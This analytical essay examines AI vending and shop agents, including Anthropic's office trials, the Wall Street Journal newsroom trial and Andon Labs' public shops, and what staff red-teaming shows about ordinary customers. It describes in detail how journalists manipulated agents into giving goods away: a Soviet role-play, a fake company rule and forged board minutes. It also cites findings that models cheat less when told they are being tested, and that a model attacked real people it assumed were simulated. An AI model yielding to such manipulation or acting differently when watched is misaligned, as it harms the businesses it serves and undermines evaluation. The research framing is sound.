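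The evidence is mixed on whether agents behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In a quick and tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. With the same change, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

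A simulated shop gave the opposite result. Backlund told Latent Space that a Vending-Bench agent behaved even worse when Andon Labs told it that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody. That message implied that the agent's conduct didn't matter, whereas the earlier one implied that somebody was judging it.

Hsu and Arnesen found a similar distinction at OpenAI. They gave agents long tasks with warnings or restrictions along the way and compared the results with those from similar situations in real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results substantially, for the better if the explanation was correct and for the worse if it was wrong. The models seemed to respond to the researchers' apparent wishes, as the people in de Quidt's experiments did.

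An office shop is confusing for such a model because it is both a test and a real business. An agent that noticed the testing might become stricter with everyone and turn away honest customers. It might also conclude that the customers and their money weren't real, and take less care with both.

Something like this second mistake has happened outside the shops. During a test of hacking ability in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. In the office shops, strange customers would give an agent fairly good reasons to suspect a test, which could make the mistake more likely.

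This problem could shrink as the novelty fades. A newer model would probably be less suspicious of bored employees than of excited ones, because someone who only wants a soft drink gives it little reason for suspicion. The quiet months of a staff trial may therefore be better evidence of how an agent treats ordinary customers than the months that produced the famous stories.

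## What happened when journalists replaced the employees?

In late 2025, as its employees lost interest in tricking Claudius, Anthropic offered the shop to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. The trial lasted three weeks and left the shop bankrupt. Journalists talked two versions of the agent into giving everything away, so customers evidently didn't need to work at an AI lab to do this. But Anthropic had invited the journalists to attack the agent, so they don't represent ordinary customers either.

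### A cabinet with no lock

The main account of the trial is The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), by Joanna Stern, then the newspaper's technology columnist. In mid-November, Anthropic asked her whether the newsroom wanted to be the first outsiders to try a newer version of the agent. She agreed because it sounded fun.

Andon Labs supplied a cabinet with a large refrigerator bolted to its side and a touch screen for payment. It had no locks or sensors, so the shop relied on people's honesty and a makeshift security camera that Stern attached to the top. She also took in deliveries, stocked the shelves and recorded the inventory. Claudius's only information about the stock came from her records and the payments made at the screen.

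The shop began with $1,000. The newsroom tested the setups from both phases of Anthropic's trial. In the first version, Claudius ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and needed Stern's approval for every purchase. In the second, which started after about a week, it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported to Seymour Cash and could place orders of up to $80 without approval.

### How the first version gave in

While the Slack channel still had few members, Claudius refused to stock cigarettes, expressed concern about selling underwear, and said it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. It resisted less after the channel opened to the wider newsroom.

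Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, tried to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. After hours and more than 140 messages, Claudius took on the role and announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", two hours on the following Monday when everything in the machine would be free. It presented the giveaway as market research.

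Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, told Claudius that it was breaking a Journal rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The rule was fake, but Claudius set all prices to zero. Long's promotion may have made this easier, since free goods were less unusual for an agent that had just planned a giveaway.

Around the same time, Claudius bought the PlayStation it had ruled out, because someone persuaded it that the console would serve "marketing purposes". It also bought a live betta fish and bottles of Manischewitz, a sweet kosher wine. It gave all of these away, and the journalists nearly got fresh emu eggs too.

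Every purchase in this version needed Stern's approval, so she presumably approved the PlayStation. She was preparing an article and a video about the trial, which gave her a good reason to let Claudius buy it. The purchase shows how far people could push Claudius, but Andon Labs checked large orders at Anthropic's office and would probably have stopped this one there.

Stern wrote that Claudius was more than $1,000 in the red by the end of the first version. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* treated this as the shop's total loss, which would have used up its starting balance. Wilkins, in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine*, described the shop as about $1,000 in debt, which would mean a total loss of about $2,000. The smaller figure fits better with Stern's headline, which put the loss at hundreds of dollars. The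 headline may account for the newsroom's return of the PlayStation, since a refund of roughly $500 would have halved a $1,000 loss.

### The boardroom coup

The second version began well. Seymour Cash ended the free promotion, and Claudius went back to refusing price cuts and special requests. Long then returned with a PDF that supposedly proved the shop was a public-benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose goes beyond profit. The shop's stated mission included "fun, joy and excitement" for the Journal's employees. She added forged board meeting notes that named people from the Slack channel as board members. According to the notes, the board had suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all sales for profit.

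Claudius told Cash that the notes appeared to be fabricated and that Long seemed to be trying to usurp Cash's authority. Cash replied that its authority stood until someone proved otherwise, and told Claudius to demand confirmation from one of four named people. But after more discussion with Claudius, Cash accepted the supposed board decision, and everything was free again. The messages in The Wall Street Journal show both agents questioning the resolution before they gave in, although The Decoder wrote that they accepted it without question.

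The check that Cash proposed was weak because one of the four people was Stern and another was called Rob, presumably the same Rob whose invented rule had earlier made everything free. Asking Andon Labs, which had set up the machine, would have been safer. Stern did not say whether any of the four confirmed the meeting.

Barry defeated the first version with only an invented rule, whereas Long produced forged documents for the second. The second version may have been harder to fool, but Long may simply have enjoyed the forgery. Stern gave no separate loss for the second version, so the two versions' losses can't be compared.

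### More customers or longer conversations?

The number of customers, the length of the history and the time customers had to try tricks all increased together, so the trial can't show whether the full context window, which Anthropic and Andon Labs suspected as a cause, did the most damage.

A full context window may not explain everything. It did not seem to cause the collapses in Vending-Bench. And when Long's board papers arrived, Claudius and Cash still had the information that Cash was in charge and that the papers looked forged, but they gave in anyway. That looks more like the eagerness to please that employees had exploited at Anthropic.

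Claudius could also have failed because it had more customers, even if it was no easier to manipulate than before. Stern credited only Long and Barry, about 3% of the nearly 70 journalists, with getting the agent to make everything free. If 3% of people have the patience and imagination to do this, a group of five has a 14% chance of including at least one of them, and a group of 70 has an 88% chance. One such person is enough because a price of zero applies to every customer.

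The start of the second version slightly favours longer histories as the explanation, because Claudius resisted for a while even though the journalists were presumably all still in the channel. But it also had a better model and a new manager, and Long may have needed time to prepare her papers. A better test would keep all 70 people in the channel and erase the agent's history every morning.

More customers can cause trouble even when they aren't trying to trick the agent. Lichtenberg reported that in the later test at Fortune, the journalists sent dozens of requests at once, and the agent lost track of several orders. It recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't, then ordered everything in a rush the night before the conference. It still refused to buy firearms or marijuana, so the overload didn't make it agree to every request.

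### Were journalists better at this than employees?

*This AI Vending Machine Was Tricked Into Giving Away Everything*, a post on kottke.org, describes it as unsurprising that the journalists fooled the machine much more effectively than Anthropic's staff had. The losses appear to support this comparison. The newsroom lost more than $1,000 in about a week with the first version, whereas Anthropic's shop, running on the same model, had lost a little over $200 in about a month. But the trials differed in other ways that could explain the gap.

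| | Anthropic employees | Journal journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of language models | High | Presumably lower for most |
| Stake in Anthropic | Yes | No |
| Likely reasons to attack | Fun, helping the research | Fun, a story to publish |
| Shared Slack channel | Yes | Yes |
| Knew about the experiment | Yes | Yes |
| Who checked purchases | Andon Labs | Stern, though not small orders in the second version |
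| Customers who warned the agent | Several | None in Stern's account |

The last two rows could explain much of the difference. Refusing to buy the PlayStation would have prevented a large part of the newsroom's spending, even if the journalists had been just as persuasive. The journalists also had less reason than the employees to warn Claudius, because objecting to free snacks would have spoiled the fun and perhaps hurt their article.

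The trial is better evidence about expertise, which clearly wasn't necessary to manipulate the agent. The journalists pretended that the machine was somewhere else, invented a company rule and forged board papers, none of which requires knowing how a language model works. False claims about authority had also worked for Anthropic's employees. AI experts might still have needed fewer messages than Long did.

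Long did have other useful knowledge. Stern credited her with a deep understanding of corporate coups and boardroom power plays, which few customers would have. But a customer without that background could get help from a chatbot. Stern thought it obvious that an AI had written the board document, and Claude wrote the forged hotel letter in the Fortune test.

Ordinary customers would be less likely to want to do any of this. The journalists were making a video, and a shop that simply sold drinks at a profit would have made a dull one. In Semafor's *Joanna Stern on how AI told her to quit* (2026), an interview about Stern's new media company, co-host Max Tani described the trial as an attempt to jailbreak the machine and asked what she would do next. She answered, "Still stunts."

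Free drinks can't have been the main attraction either. In his blog post *Prepare for That Stupid World*, the writer and engineer Ploum (2025) was astonished that journalists had spent hours chatting with a bot and even queued for a free Coke. He pointed out that the drink cost only a few minutes of minimum-wage work. The effort makes more sense as a game, and Stern recalled that her colleagues had teased Claudius and tried to outsmart it together. Someone buying a drink alone between meetings would usually find it easier to pay.

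### Was it a disaster or a useful test?

Stern called the trial a complete disaster. This is hard to dispute as a judgement on the business, since the shop gave away nearly all its stock and went bankrupt. Anthropic's Logan Graham judged it as a test. He called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers" he had ever seen, and treated everything that broke as something to fix. He also said earlier models would have done far worse, but no earlier model had run the newsroom's shop for comparison.

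Graham added that the model in the shop had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic offers to the public. This could explain why Claudius offered to buy stun guns, pepper spray and cigarettes. It explains the free snacks less convincingly, because safeguards against harmful requests would not obviously stop a shop from setting a price of zero.

Ploum considered the trial "pure advertising" for both the Journal and Anthropic, because it presented the agent as funny and in need of improvement and left out the question of why a snack machine should have a chatbot at all. The blog FlowingData assumed that Anthropic had known what would happen. Anthropic had seen similar failures in its own office and chose the newsroom as an adversarial setting, so it must have expected some failures. The trial is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic misjudged its agent. The agent did fail, though, even if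 the publicity may have suited the company.

WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025), an introduction to a radio interview with Stern, advised people not to rush to hire an AI bot for their vending machine unless they wanted to lose a lot of money. Wilkins wrote that the newspaper had used Anthropic's most advanced model, but the reported loss came from the first version, which ran on a model Anthropic had already replaced in its own shop.

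The trial also entered public records of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, a collection of reports about AI failures, lists the AI as the main cause and the outcome as unintentional. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an entry with AI-generated text, mentions that users manipulated the agent, but includes the trial because the agent's decisions led directly to a financial loss. However, Anthropic had asked the journalists to look for ways to cause a loss. Anyone using these records to estimate how often shopkeeping agents fail would need to separate this case from losses in shops where nobody had asked customers to attack the agent.

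## How do members of the public treat AI sellers?

Andon Labs opened a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm to the public in April 2026. Customers haggled with the agents, and at least one customer got an unreasonably large discount, but the published accounts don't describe anything like the forged board papers or the $50,000 of credit. Both businesses struggled mainly because they ordered too much and sold too little.

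### Who came?

Andon Market opened on 10 April on Union Street, an expensive shopping street. Its agent, Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and had $100,000, a debit card and instructions to make a profit. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) found that some shoppers had come specially for the experiment, while others learned about it only once inside. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, describes a visiting couple from Sydney who had used AI to help plan their trip and intended to take their first driverless taxi that afternoon.

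Accounts of the café's customers conflict. According to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, a report from the news agency AFP, 50 to 80 curious people came each day, including an AI researcher. But Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) claimed that most customers drank their coffee and left without knowing that the manager was an AI. This is hard to believe of most customers, because a large screen in the café described the experiment and showed its revenue and bank balance in real time, though someone in a hurry could have missed it.

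If some customers really didn't know about the study, their behaviour would be the best evidence so far of how people act when unaware of one. But these customers would have ordered from a human barista and never dealt with the agent, so their good behaviour would be weak evidence of how they would treat an AI seller.

In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the shop opened, Luna acknowledged that some people came out of curiosity and that novelty "brings people in once". The café's later figures support this. In November Tuutti reported fewer than ten purchases on most days, so if AFP's figure was accurate, trade had fallen by at least 80%. The comparison is rough because some of the people AFP counted may not have bought anything.

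### What did they buy?

Luna stocked candles, books, granola, soap, tungsten cubes, and mugs with a smiley-face logo it had designed for the shop. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna said that people were asking about the cubes by email, by phone and in Google reviews, but that tea and chocolate sold more. The agent had just put a couple of cubes on display at $225 each. Unlike Claudius, it had set a price above cost. The cubes had cost $162 each, which left a margin of 28%.

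The interest in cubes more likely arose because some of these people had read about the office shop and wanted to join in the joke than because Anthropic's employees had discovered something the public wanted too. Luna's reports of its own sales are also unreliable, since it told Sherwood News a few weeks after opening that the shop was "on track". The reports of ordinary purchases are more plausible because they are less entertaining.

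Two deals brought in $1,269, or 27% of the roughly $4,660 that the café earned in its first two weeks. PYMNTS reported that one customer paid $952 for 300 free-coffee codes to hand out, and a start-up paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months. A start-up would have less reason to pay for this at a café that nobody was writing about.

The coffee codes resemble the credit that an office agent sold during its $1 Happy Hour, because in both cases customers paid in advance for goods to collect later. But the office agent agreed to accept two cents for each dollar of credit, while Mona, the café's agent, got $3.17 a cup, which probably covers the ingredients. The café also keeps the money for unused codes.

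### Did they try to trick the agents?

A staff member at Andon Market told Sources that the most consistent thing customers did was barter with Luna, the AI agent, and ask for discounts. This is the nearest thing to a measure of how the public treated the agent, but it is one person's impression from the first weeks.

The shop's design encouraged haggling. Its founders left out price tags so that customers would have to interact with Luna. To learn a price, a customer picked up a telephone receiver attached to an iPad and described the item. Luna would then say something like "Nice choice!" and ask for $28 for a mug or $14 for a handful of pistachios. Customers also had to call Luna to complete a purchase, although this wasn't technically necessary. Someone who hears a high price from a cheerful voice, with no price tag to check it against, has a good opportunity to ask for a lower one, even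 if they might never haggle over a mug with a printed price.

The café customer who got 99% off went further than haggling, but only had to ask. Mona's case shows that a member of the public can discover how readily the agents accommodate customers without working at an AI lab or being invited to attack them, though it doesn't show how many others tried.

The public premises made larger tricks harder. Customers at Andon Market spoke to Luna one at a time, so they couldn't read and reuse an argument that had worked for someone else, as employees could in Slack. At the café, people could order from the staff instead of Mona. Human workers could also notice if someone tried to leave with a bag of free goods. The apparent lack of elaborate fraud may therefore be due as much to the setting as to the public's better behavior.

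There is also less evidence about the public than about employees. In the offices, Andon Labs could read nearly every message, and it published the strangest ones. If a shopper tried and failed to talk Luna into a free candle, people outside the shop would usually not hear about it.

### Sales against costs

The café's finances can be followed through several reports. The table converts kronor to dollars at the rate that PYMNTS used.

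| Date in 2026 | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| First 14 days from 18 April | Sales of 44,000 kronor ($4,660) |
| 11 May | Sales of over $5,700; under $5,000 left of a budget of more than $21,000 |
| June | 18,486 kronor ($1,960) left of 300,000 ($31,800) |
| November | Fewer than ten purchases on most days |

The May figures come from Brooks's Associated Press report, *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish cafe* (2026), and the June figures come from Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026). The starting budget is about $10,000 larger in the June report. Andon Labs may have added money between the two reports, or the reports may have counted the budget differently.

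If both sales totals are right, the café took about $1,040 in the ten days after its first two weeks, or roughly $100 a day, down from $333. Part of the drop would come from the coffee codes and the pastry, since the first two weeks averaged about $240 a day without them. The Associated Press may also have received its total a few days before publication, in which case the $1,040 covers fewer than ten days. Even so, business seems to have begun to fall within weeks of the opening.

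Brooks noted that much of the café's budget had gone on one-time set-up costs, so the shrinking balance exaggerates the daily losses. The token costs in the November report are more worrying for the business. On many days, these fees for the text that Mona's model reads and writes equalled or exceeded the café's revenue. At an average of $6 a purchase, for example, ten purchases would bring in $60, all of which could go on running the manager, leaving nothing for coffee beans, rent or a barista.

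Andon Market's costs were higher still. Rent was $7,500 a month, and the lowest-paid workers earned $22 an hour. If one of them worked eight hours a day for 30 days, rent and that one wage would total $12,780. Luna told Sherwood News that it aimed for an average margin in the mid-30s. At 35%, the shop would need to sell about $36,500 of goods a month to cover those two costs, equivalent to more than 40 of the $28 mugs every day.

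The shop doesn't seem to have come close to making a profit. Soon after it opened, The Star reported a loss of $13,000. Other sources gave $13,000 as the amount Luna had spent on running the shop, in which case the loss would be smaller by the value of its sales. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. A shop assistant told Axios that they were "not pushing sales".

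### The same mistakes without the office pranks

Several failures from the office shops returned in the public ones, although the customers were different. The table compares them.

| Problem | Office shops | Public shop and café |
|---|---|---|
| Too few sales | About $28 a user by August 2025 | Under ten café purchases on most days in November 2026 |
| Poor choice of stock | Coke Zero beside free cans | Too many candles; eggs for a café without a stove |
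| Buying too much | About 40 tungsten cubes, after many requests | 1,000 toilet seat covers; 6,000 napkins |
| Forgetting | Discount codes returned within days | Luna forgot its own attendance policy; Mona forgot past orders |
| False promises | Delivery in person | Phone calls that the agent could not make |
| Bad deals | Many discounts, free goods and credits | Frequent haggling; at least one 99% discount |

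Forgetting is the clearest example of a problem that the office customers did not cause. Hanna Petersson, who works at Andon Labs, told the Associated Press that Mona's ordering mistakes probably came from its limited context window, because Mona forgot orders once they dropped out of the window. PYMNTS reported that Mona once placed ten orders with the same supplier within 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees.

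In a more serious memory failure, Luna forgot an attendance policy it had written. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reported that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the policy. Neither case involved a customer, so it is less likely that employees' long, confusing conversations were the main reason Claudius kept returning to policies it had abandoned.

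The agents over-ordered for different reasons in the two settings. Claudius bought cubes because employees kept asking for them. Luna bought toilet seat covers for the employees' bathroom and then listed them as merchandise, and Mona bought canned tomatoes that the café could not use in any dish on its menu. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as explaining that Mona was trying to solve the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling too quickly. That aim was sensible, but canned tomatoes were the wrong product for fresh sandwiches.

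Some of these orders also look like bad guesses about demand. If each customer uses one napkin, 6,000 napkins last about three months with 65 customers a day, but about 20 months with ten.

The comparison suggests that the office customers were more useful than their reputation implies. Claudius could learn from their requests, however strange, what somebody wanted before buying anything. People who walk past Andon Market because it has too many candles don't explain why, so Luna would have to infer the reason from a lack of sales, which is harder than reading a request in Slack.

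In the public businesses, paid staff took over correcting the agent. When Mona suggested cooking its 120 eggs in a high-speed oven, the staff warned that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas also displayed Mona's worst purchases on a shelf where customers could see them. This made its mistakes part of the entertainment, and may have led customers to think that Mona was easy to fool.

### Why the comparison is not a clean one

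The public businesses had different customers from the office shops, but they also differed in almost every other way. Claudius first ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Luna began with a newer Claude model and Mona with Google's Gemini. Both public agents also had to hire and schedule staff. Luna scheduled staff so badly that its shop had to close for three days in April, which reduced sales regardless of customer demand.

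Differences in costs make the financial results especially hard to compare. By August 2025, an average office machine had total sales of about $2,000, and its host provided the space. One month's rent at Andon Market was nearly four times that amount. A shop could have polite customers and sensible prices and still lose more than Claudius did in its worst month. Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that simpler operations were going better, with the vending machines ahead of the messier café and shop. So the machines were doing best even though their customers had tried hardest to trick them.

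Publicity also affected who came. Reporters from several outlets visited Andon Market in its first weeks. In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, Barmann (2026) called the shop a marketing tool and admitted that coverage like his helped Andon Labs. Each article could also bring in more people who wanted to test the agent. These visitors didn't work for an AI lab, but many came because of the experiment. In that respect, they resemble Anthropic's employees more than they resemble ordinary shoppers.

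### Pranks on ordinary businesses

Other companies have used AI sellers with customers who had not come to see an experiment. The best-known failure happened in December 2023 at a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, whose website had a chatbot based on ChatGPT. Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told it to agree with everything a customer said and to call each answer a legally binding offer. He then offered $1 for a Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, and the chatbot agreed.

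The dealership did not sell Bakke the car. As with the $1 Cybertruck in an office shop, the agent could promise something it had no power to deliver. Bakke worked in technology and gave the model a direct instruction, so his trick was closer to what people expected of AI lab employees than most of the tricks those employees used. The case shows that such customers also turn up at ordinary businesses, but it is weaker evidence of what a typical car buyer would do.

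Aharon Horwitz, chief executive of Fullpath, which supplied the chatbot, told Business Insider that the people behind the famous conversations had come to make it do silly tricks, while normal shoppers asked about things like a brake light or a service appointment. He had an interest in defending his product, but he could also see conversations that nobody had shared online.

Taco Bell, an American fast-food chain, had a similar problem with spoken orders. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the company was reconsidering where to use its AI ordering system, which by then operated at more than 500 drive-throughs. Customers had complained about mistakes and delays, and some had played pranks on it. In a widely shared video, someone ordered 18,000 cups of water.

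The motive in that case may have differed from those in the office shops. An impossible order is a quick way to make the system hand over to a human employee, so a customer might place one out of impatience with the AI. Ordering free water also doesn't show any wish to get goods cheaply. Anyone counting adversarial customers would have to decide whether to include people who only want to avoid the agent.

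### How common are such pranks?

No company appears to have published the share of its customers who try to trick an AI seller. That share can't be estimated from viral cases, because they don't show how many pranks or ordinary purchases there were. People share conversations because they are funny, so they have no reason to post an ordinary order. Failed pranks are also less likely to spread than successful ones, and a popular video may inspire copies.

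Taco Bell did give one of the missing numbers, saying that its system had successfully handled about two million orders. If people had posted 100 prank videos, that would be one for every 20,000 successful orders, or 0.005%. Nobody has measured what share of pranks lead to a video, but if it were one in 100, there would have been 10,000 pranks, or one for every 200 successful orders.

Even a low rate of attempts could matter to a business whose agent can give away valuable goods. One prank in 200 orders is only a nuisance at a drive-through, where a human can cancel the order. But at Andon Market, one customer who persuaded Luna to set every price to zero could cost the shop more money than hundreds of honest customers had brought in.

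### A shop that opened to staff first

Opening the same shop first to employees and then to the public would help answer this question, and Amazon has done this with a shop that had no checkout. Its first Amazon Go shop, in Seattle, opened to staff in December 2016. Cameras and shelf sensors recorded what each person took, and Amazon charged them after they left. Amazon had planned to admit the public in early 2017 but did not do so until January 2018.

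Testing with employees revealed technical faults in Amazon's system. In March 2017 The Wall Street Journal reported that it had trouble when more than about 20 people were in the shop, or when someone moved an item from its usual place. Amazon's employees, like Anthropic's, also tried to trick the system for fun, which gave the company free adversarial testing. Bloomberg reported that three of them shopped in bright yellow Pikachu costumes and the system still charged them correctly.

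Amazon's employees were less useful as a sample of shoppers. According to Bloomberg, the company was still working out how to charge couples who shopped together and how to detect a child eating something in the store. It encouraged employees to come in pairs and buy lunch for each other, because they did not do so often enough on their own for engineers to study it. This is a practical way to fill a known gap in a customer population, but it works only for behaviour that the organisers have already thought of.

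Amazon Go had no AI agent for customers to flatter or deceive, so its history can't show whether the public would haggle less than employees, but it is more informative about demand. Employees buying lunch beside their own offices could show that the cameras worked, but their purchases were little evidence of whether a chain of such shops would earn enough to pay for the cameras. In January 2026, eight years after the public opening, Amazon announced that it would close its remaining Go shops.

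## What can a staff trial show about other customers?

A staff trial is good evidence that an agent has a particular weakness, but weaker evidence of how often other customers would exploit it or how much they would cost the shop. Andon Labs' founders disagreed about how realistic their office trials were, and no published trial has compared staff with other customers in a way that could settle the question.

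### Two founders, two kinds of customer

Petersson first told The Cognitive Revolution that trials in AI labs' offices were probably less realistic than simulation. After Backlund objected that people would mess with any agent they could chat to, Petersson limited his claim to customers who don't know about the agent.

With that limit, both founders could be right. Customers who don't know about the agent would just buy a snack, and Vending-Bench may predict their purchases fairly well. It remains unclear how many of the customers who can chat with the agent would cause trouble. Backlund expected "quite a lot" of mischief but gave no number.

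Petersson put more weight on real trials in an interview for PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*. He said models behaved very differently in real life, mainly because human customers could interact with the agent, and that real-world safety measures needed real deployments. This is consistent with his other view, because a simulation can be better at predicting ordinary sales while an office trial is better at showing what people can talk an agent into.

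Andon Labs gave up some realism in exchange for free red teaming, which was a good choice for finding flaws. If staff tried to trick each of its seven machines three times per working day, they would make about 440 attempts a month. A flaw that showed up in one attempt out of 100 would then have a 99% chance of appearing within a month, compared with 26% at a public shop with one attempt a day.

### A flaw, its frequency and its cost

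One clear case is enough to show that a flaw exists. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) relied on this reasoning in *Agents of Chaos*, a study that resembled the office trials. They invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, a chat server and control of their own computers. One agent refused a researcher's request for a Social Security number contained in an email, but revealed it when asked for the whole email. Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such weaknesses existed, and said explicitly that they were not estimating failure rates.

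The conversation about $50,000 of credit also shows that the agent could agree to such a deal. The customer's job hardly matters here, because the model would probably have given a similar answer to anyone else who typed the same words. The model and scaffold matter more, because developers may have fixed the flaw since then. Related weaknesses persist in newer models, however. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reported that nine of ten leading models bypassed their users' rules and raised spending limits.

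A trial in which every attack fails is less conclusive. If employees try a trick 300 times and it never works, its true success rate could still be as high as 1% (three divided by the number of attempts, at 95% confidence). Other customers might also try tricks the employees didn't think of.

How often a flaw will cause trouble depends on the share of contacts that are attacks and the share of attacks that succeed. A contact is one customer's dealings with the shop on one occasion. If 10% of attacks succeed, a shop where 30% of contacts are attacks will have three successful attacks per 100 contacts, and a shop where 2% are attacks will have one per 500. A staff trial could measure the success rate, but it can't show how many people would attack an agent somewhere else.

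Even the success rate may not carry over to another business. Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, tested five models with 100 scripted attempts by customers to get benefits they weren't entitled to. The attempts succeeded about 56% of the time against airline support agents, but only 13% to 17% of the time against agents for a bank, a car dealer and a shopping hotline. After adjusting for the type of service, they succeeded about four times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the least vulnerable. Zhang scored only the agent's first reply, so the results don't cover the long conversations that Backlund found effective.

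### The same agent in two shops

An example with invented numbers shows how much the mix of customers can matter. Suppose an ordinary contact earns a shop $1.50 and an adversarial one costs it $8. If *p* is the adversarial share, the average profit per contact is

$$1.50(1-p) - 8p = 1.50 - 9.50p.$$

| Adversarial share | Earned from ordinary contacts, per 1,000 contacts | Lost on adversarial contacts | Profit | Profit per contact |
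|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | $1,470 | $160 | $1,310 | $1.31 |
| About 16% | $1,263 | $1,263 | $0 | $0 |
| 30% | $1,050 | $2,400 | −$1,350 | −$1.35 |

The agent behaves the same way in all three rows. It would make money in a shop where adversarial contacts were rare, but someone who saw only the shop where they made up 30% of contacts might conclude that the agent couldn't run a business.

Combining the two dollar figures from a staff trial with another shop's adversarial share gives that shop's profit only if the figures stay the same when the customers change. There are several reasons why they might not.

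Spillover is one of them. Suppose each adversarial contact produces a discount code that ten ordinary customers use, turning a $1.50 profit on each into a $1 loss. In an office with 30% adversarial contacts, there would be enough codes for everyone, and the researchers would find that ordinary contacts lost $1 each. If they assumed that ordinary customers would lose the shop the same amount elsewhere, they would predict that a shop with 2% adversarial contacts would lose $1,140 per 1,000 contacts. But that shop would have only 20 codes, used by 200 people, and would make $810.

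Rare, very large losses cause a different problem. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 adversarial contacts cost $3 each and the other one costs $5,000. The average is about $8, but a trial with 300 adversarial contacts has a 74% chance of missing the expensive one. It would record an average loss of $3, and the shop would seem able to survive an adversarial share of up to 33%. If the expensive contact occurred once in the trial, the average would be nearly $20 and the apparent limit would fall to about 7%. The office trials included a very large loss of this kind. The paper loss on the credit deal was about three and a half times the total sales of all seven machines.

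The largest possible loss also depends on how much money the agent controls. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution about an agent with roughly $1,600 that tried to buy five items at about $500 each. It couldn't afford all five, so it bought three and had about $100 left. An agent like this could lose far more with a budget of $100,000. Backlund expected to set a spending limit once the agents could make purchases on their own. The worst loss on a purchase would then depend mostly on that limit.

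Finally, ordinary contacts may be worth less in another shop. Anthropic's employees wanted branded goods that few other people would buy, and some of them warned the agent about bad deals. If an ordinary contact earned only 15 cents, the shop with 2% adversarial contacts would lose about $13 per 1,000 contacts. Even at $1.31 a contact, a shop would need about 190 contacts a day just to cover rent of $7,500 a month, which is what Andon Market pays.

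### Are well-meaning customers safe?

Agents can also do harm when the user means well, although the example assumes that only adversarial contacts lead to losses. In *OpenAgentSafety*, Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave agents 356 tasks with working software tools. Some tasks involved only a well-meaning user, some had a malicious user, and others had a well-meaning user and someone else in the conversation who was malicious. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model in Anthropic's first shop, behaved unsafely in about 86% of the tasks that involved only a well-meaning user, and in 30% of those with a malicious user.

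The tasks with well-meaning users often had an easy but unsafe solution and differed from the hostile-user tasks in more than the user's motive, so the percentages don't show that polite customers are more dangerous than hostile ones. They also leave out tasks in which the agent got stuck before reaching the risky step. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better with well-meaning users, so the figure is out of date for newer models. But the pattern matches the first shop, where Claudius refused dangerous requests and agreed to friendly ones that lost money. In one of the tasks, models approved large discounts for persuasive customers who weren't entitled to them.

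Two other studies look only at harm from innocent requests. *BARC-Bench* (2026) uses only legitimate workplace requests. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026), every instruction is harmless in itself, and the danger appears only as the agent carries it out. Neither study can show how much difference a customer's intent makes, because neither includes malicious users for comparison.

A pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came closer to the comparison that the shops lack. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven AI applications for planning travel, planning meals or discussing television series without spoilers. Some testers had instructions to make an application break its rules. Others used it normally, for example to plan a meal that met their dietary restrictions.

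NIST (2025) published example results for three applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

| Application | Rule violations, attackers | Rule violations, ordinary users | Overall score, attackers | Overall score, ordinary users |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Travel | 3.87 | 3.42 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television | 5.40 | 3.26 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meals | 4.24 | 2.50 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

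All three applications had fewer problems with rule violations in normal use than in red-teaming, but none was free of them. The gap was small for travel and much larger for television and meals, so no single adjustment would convert red-team results into results for ordinary users. The scores combine several judgements and are not percentages of conversations.

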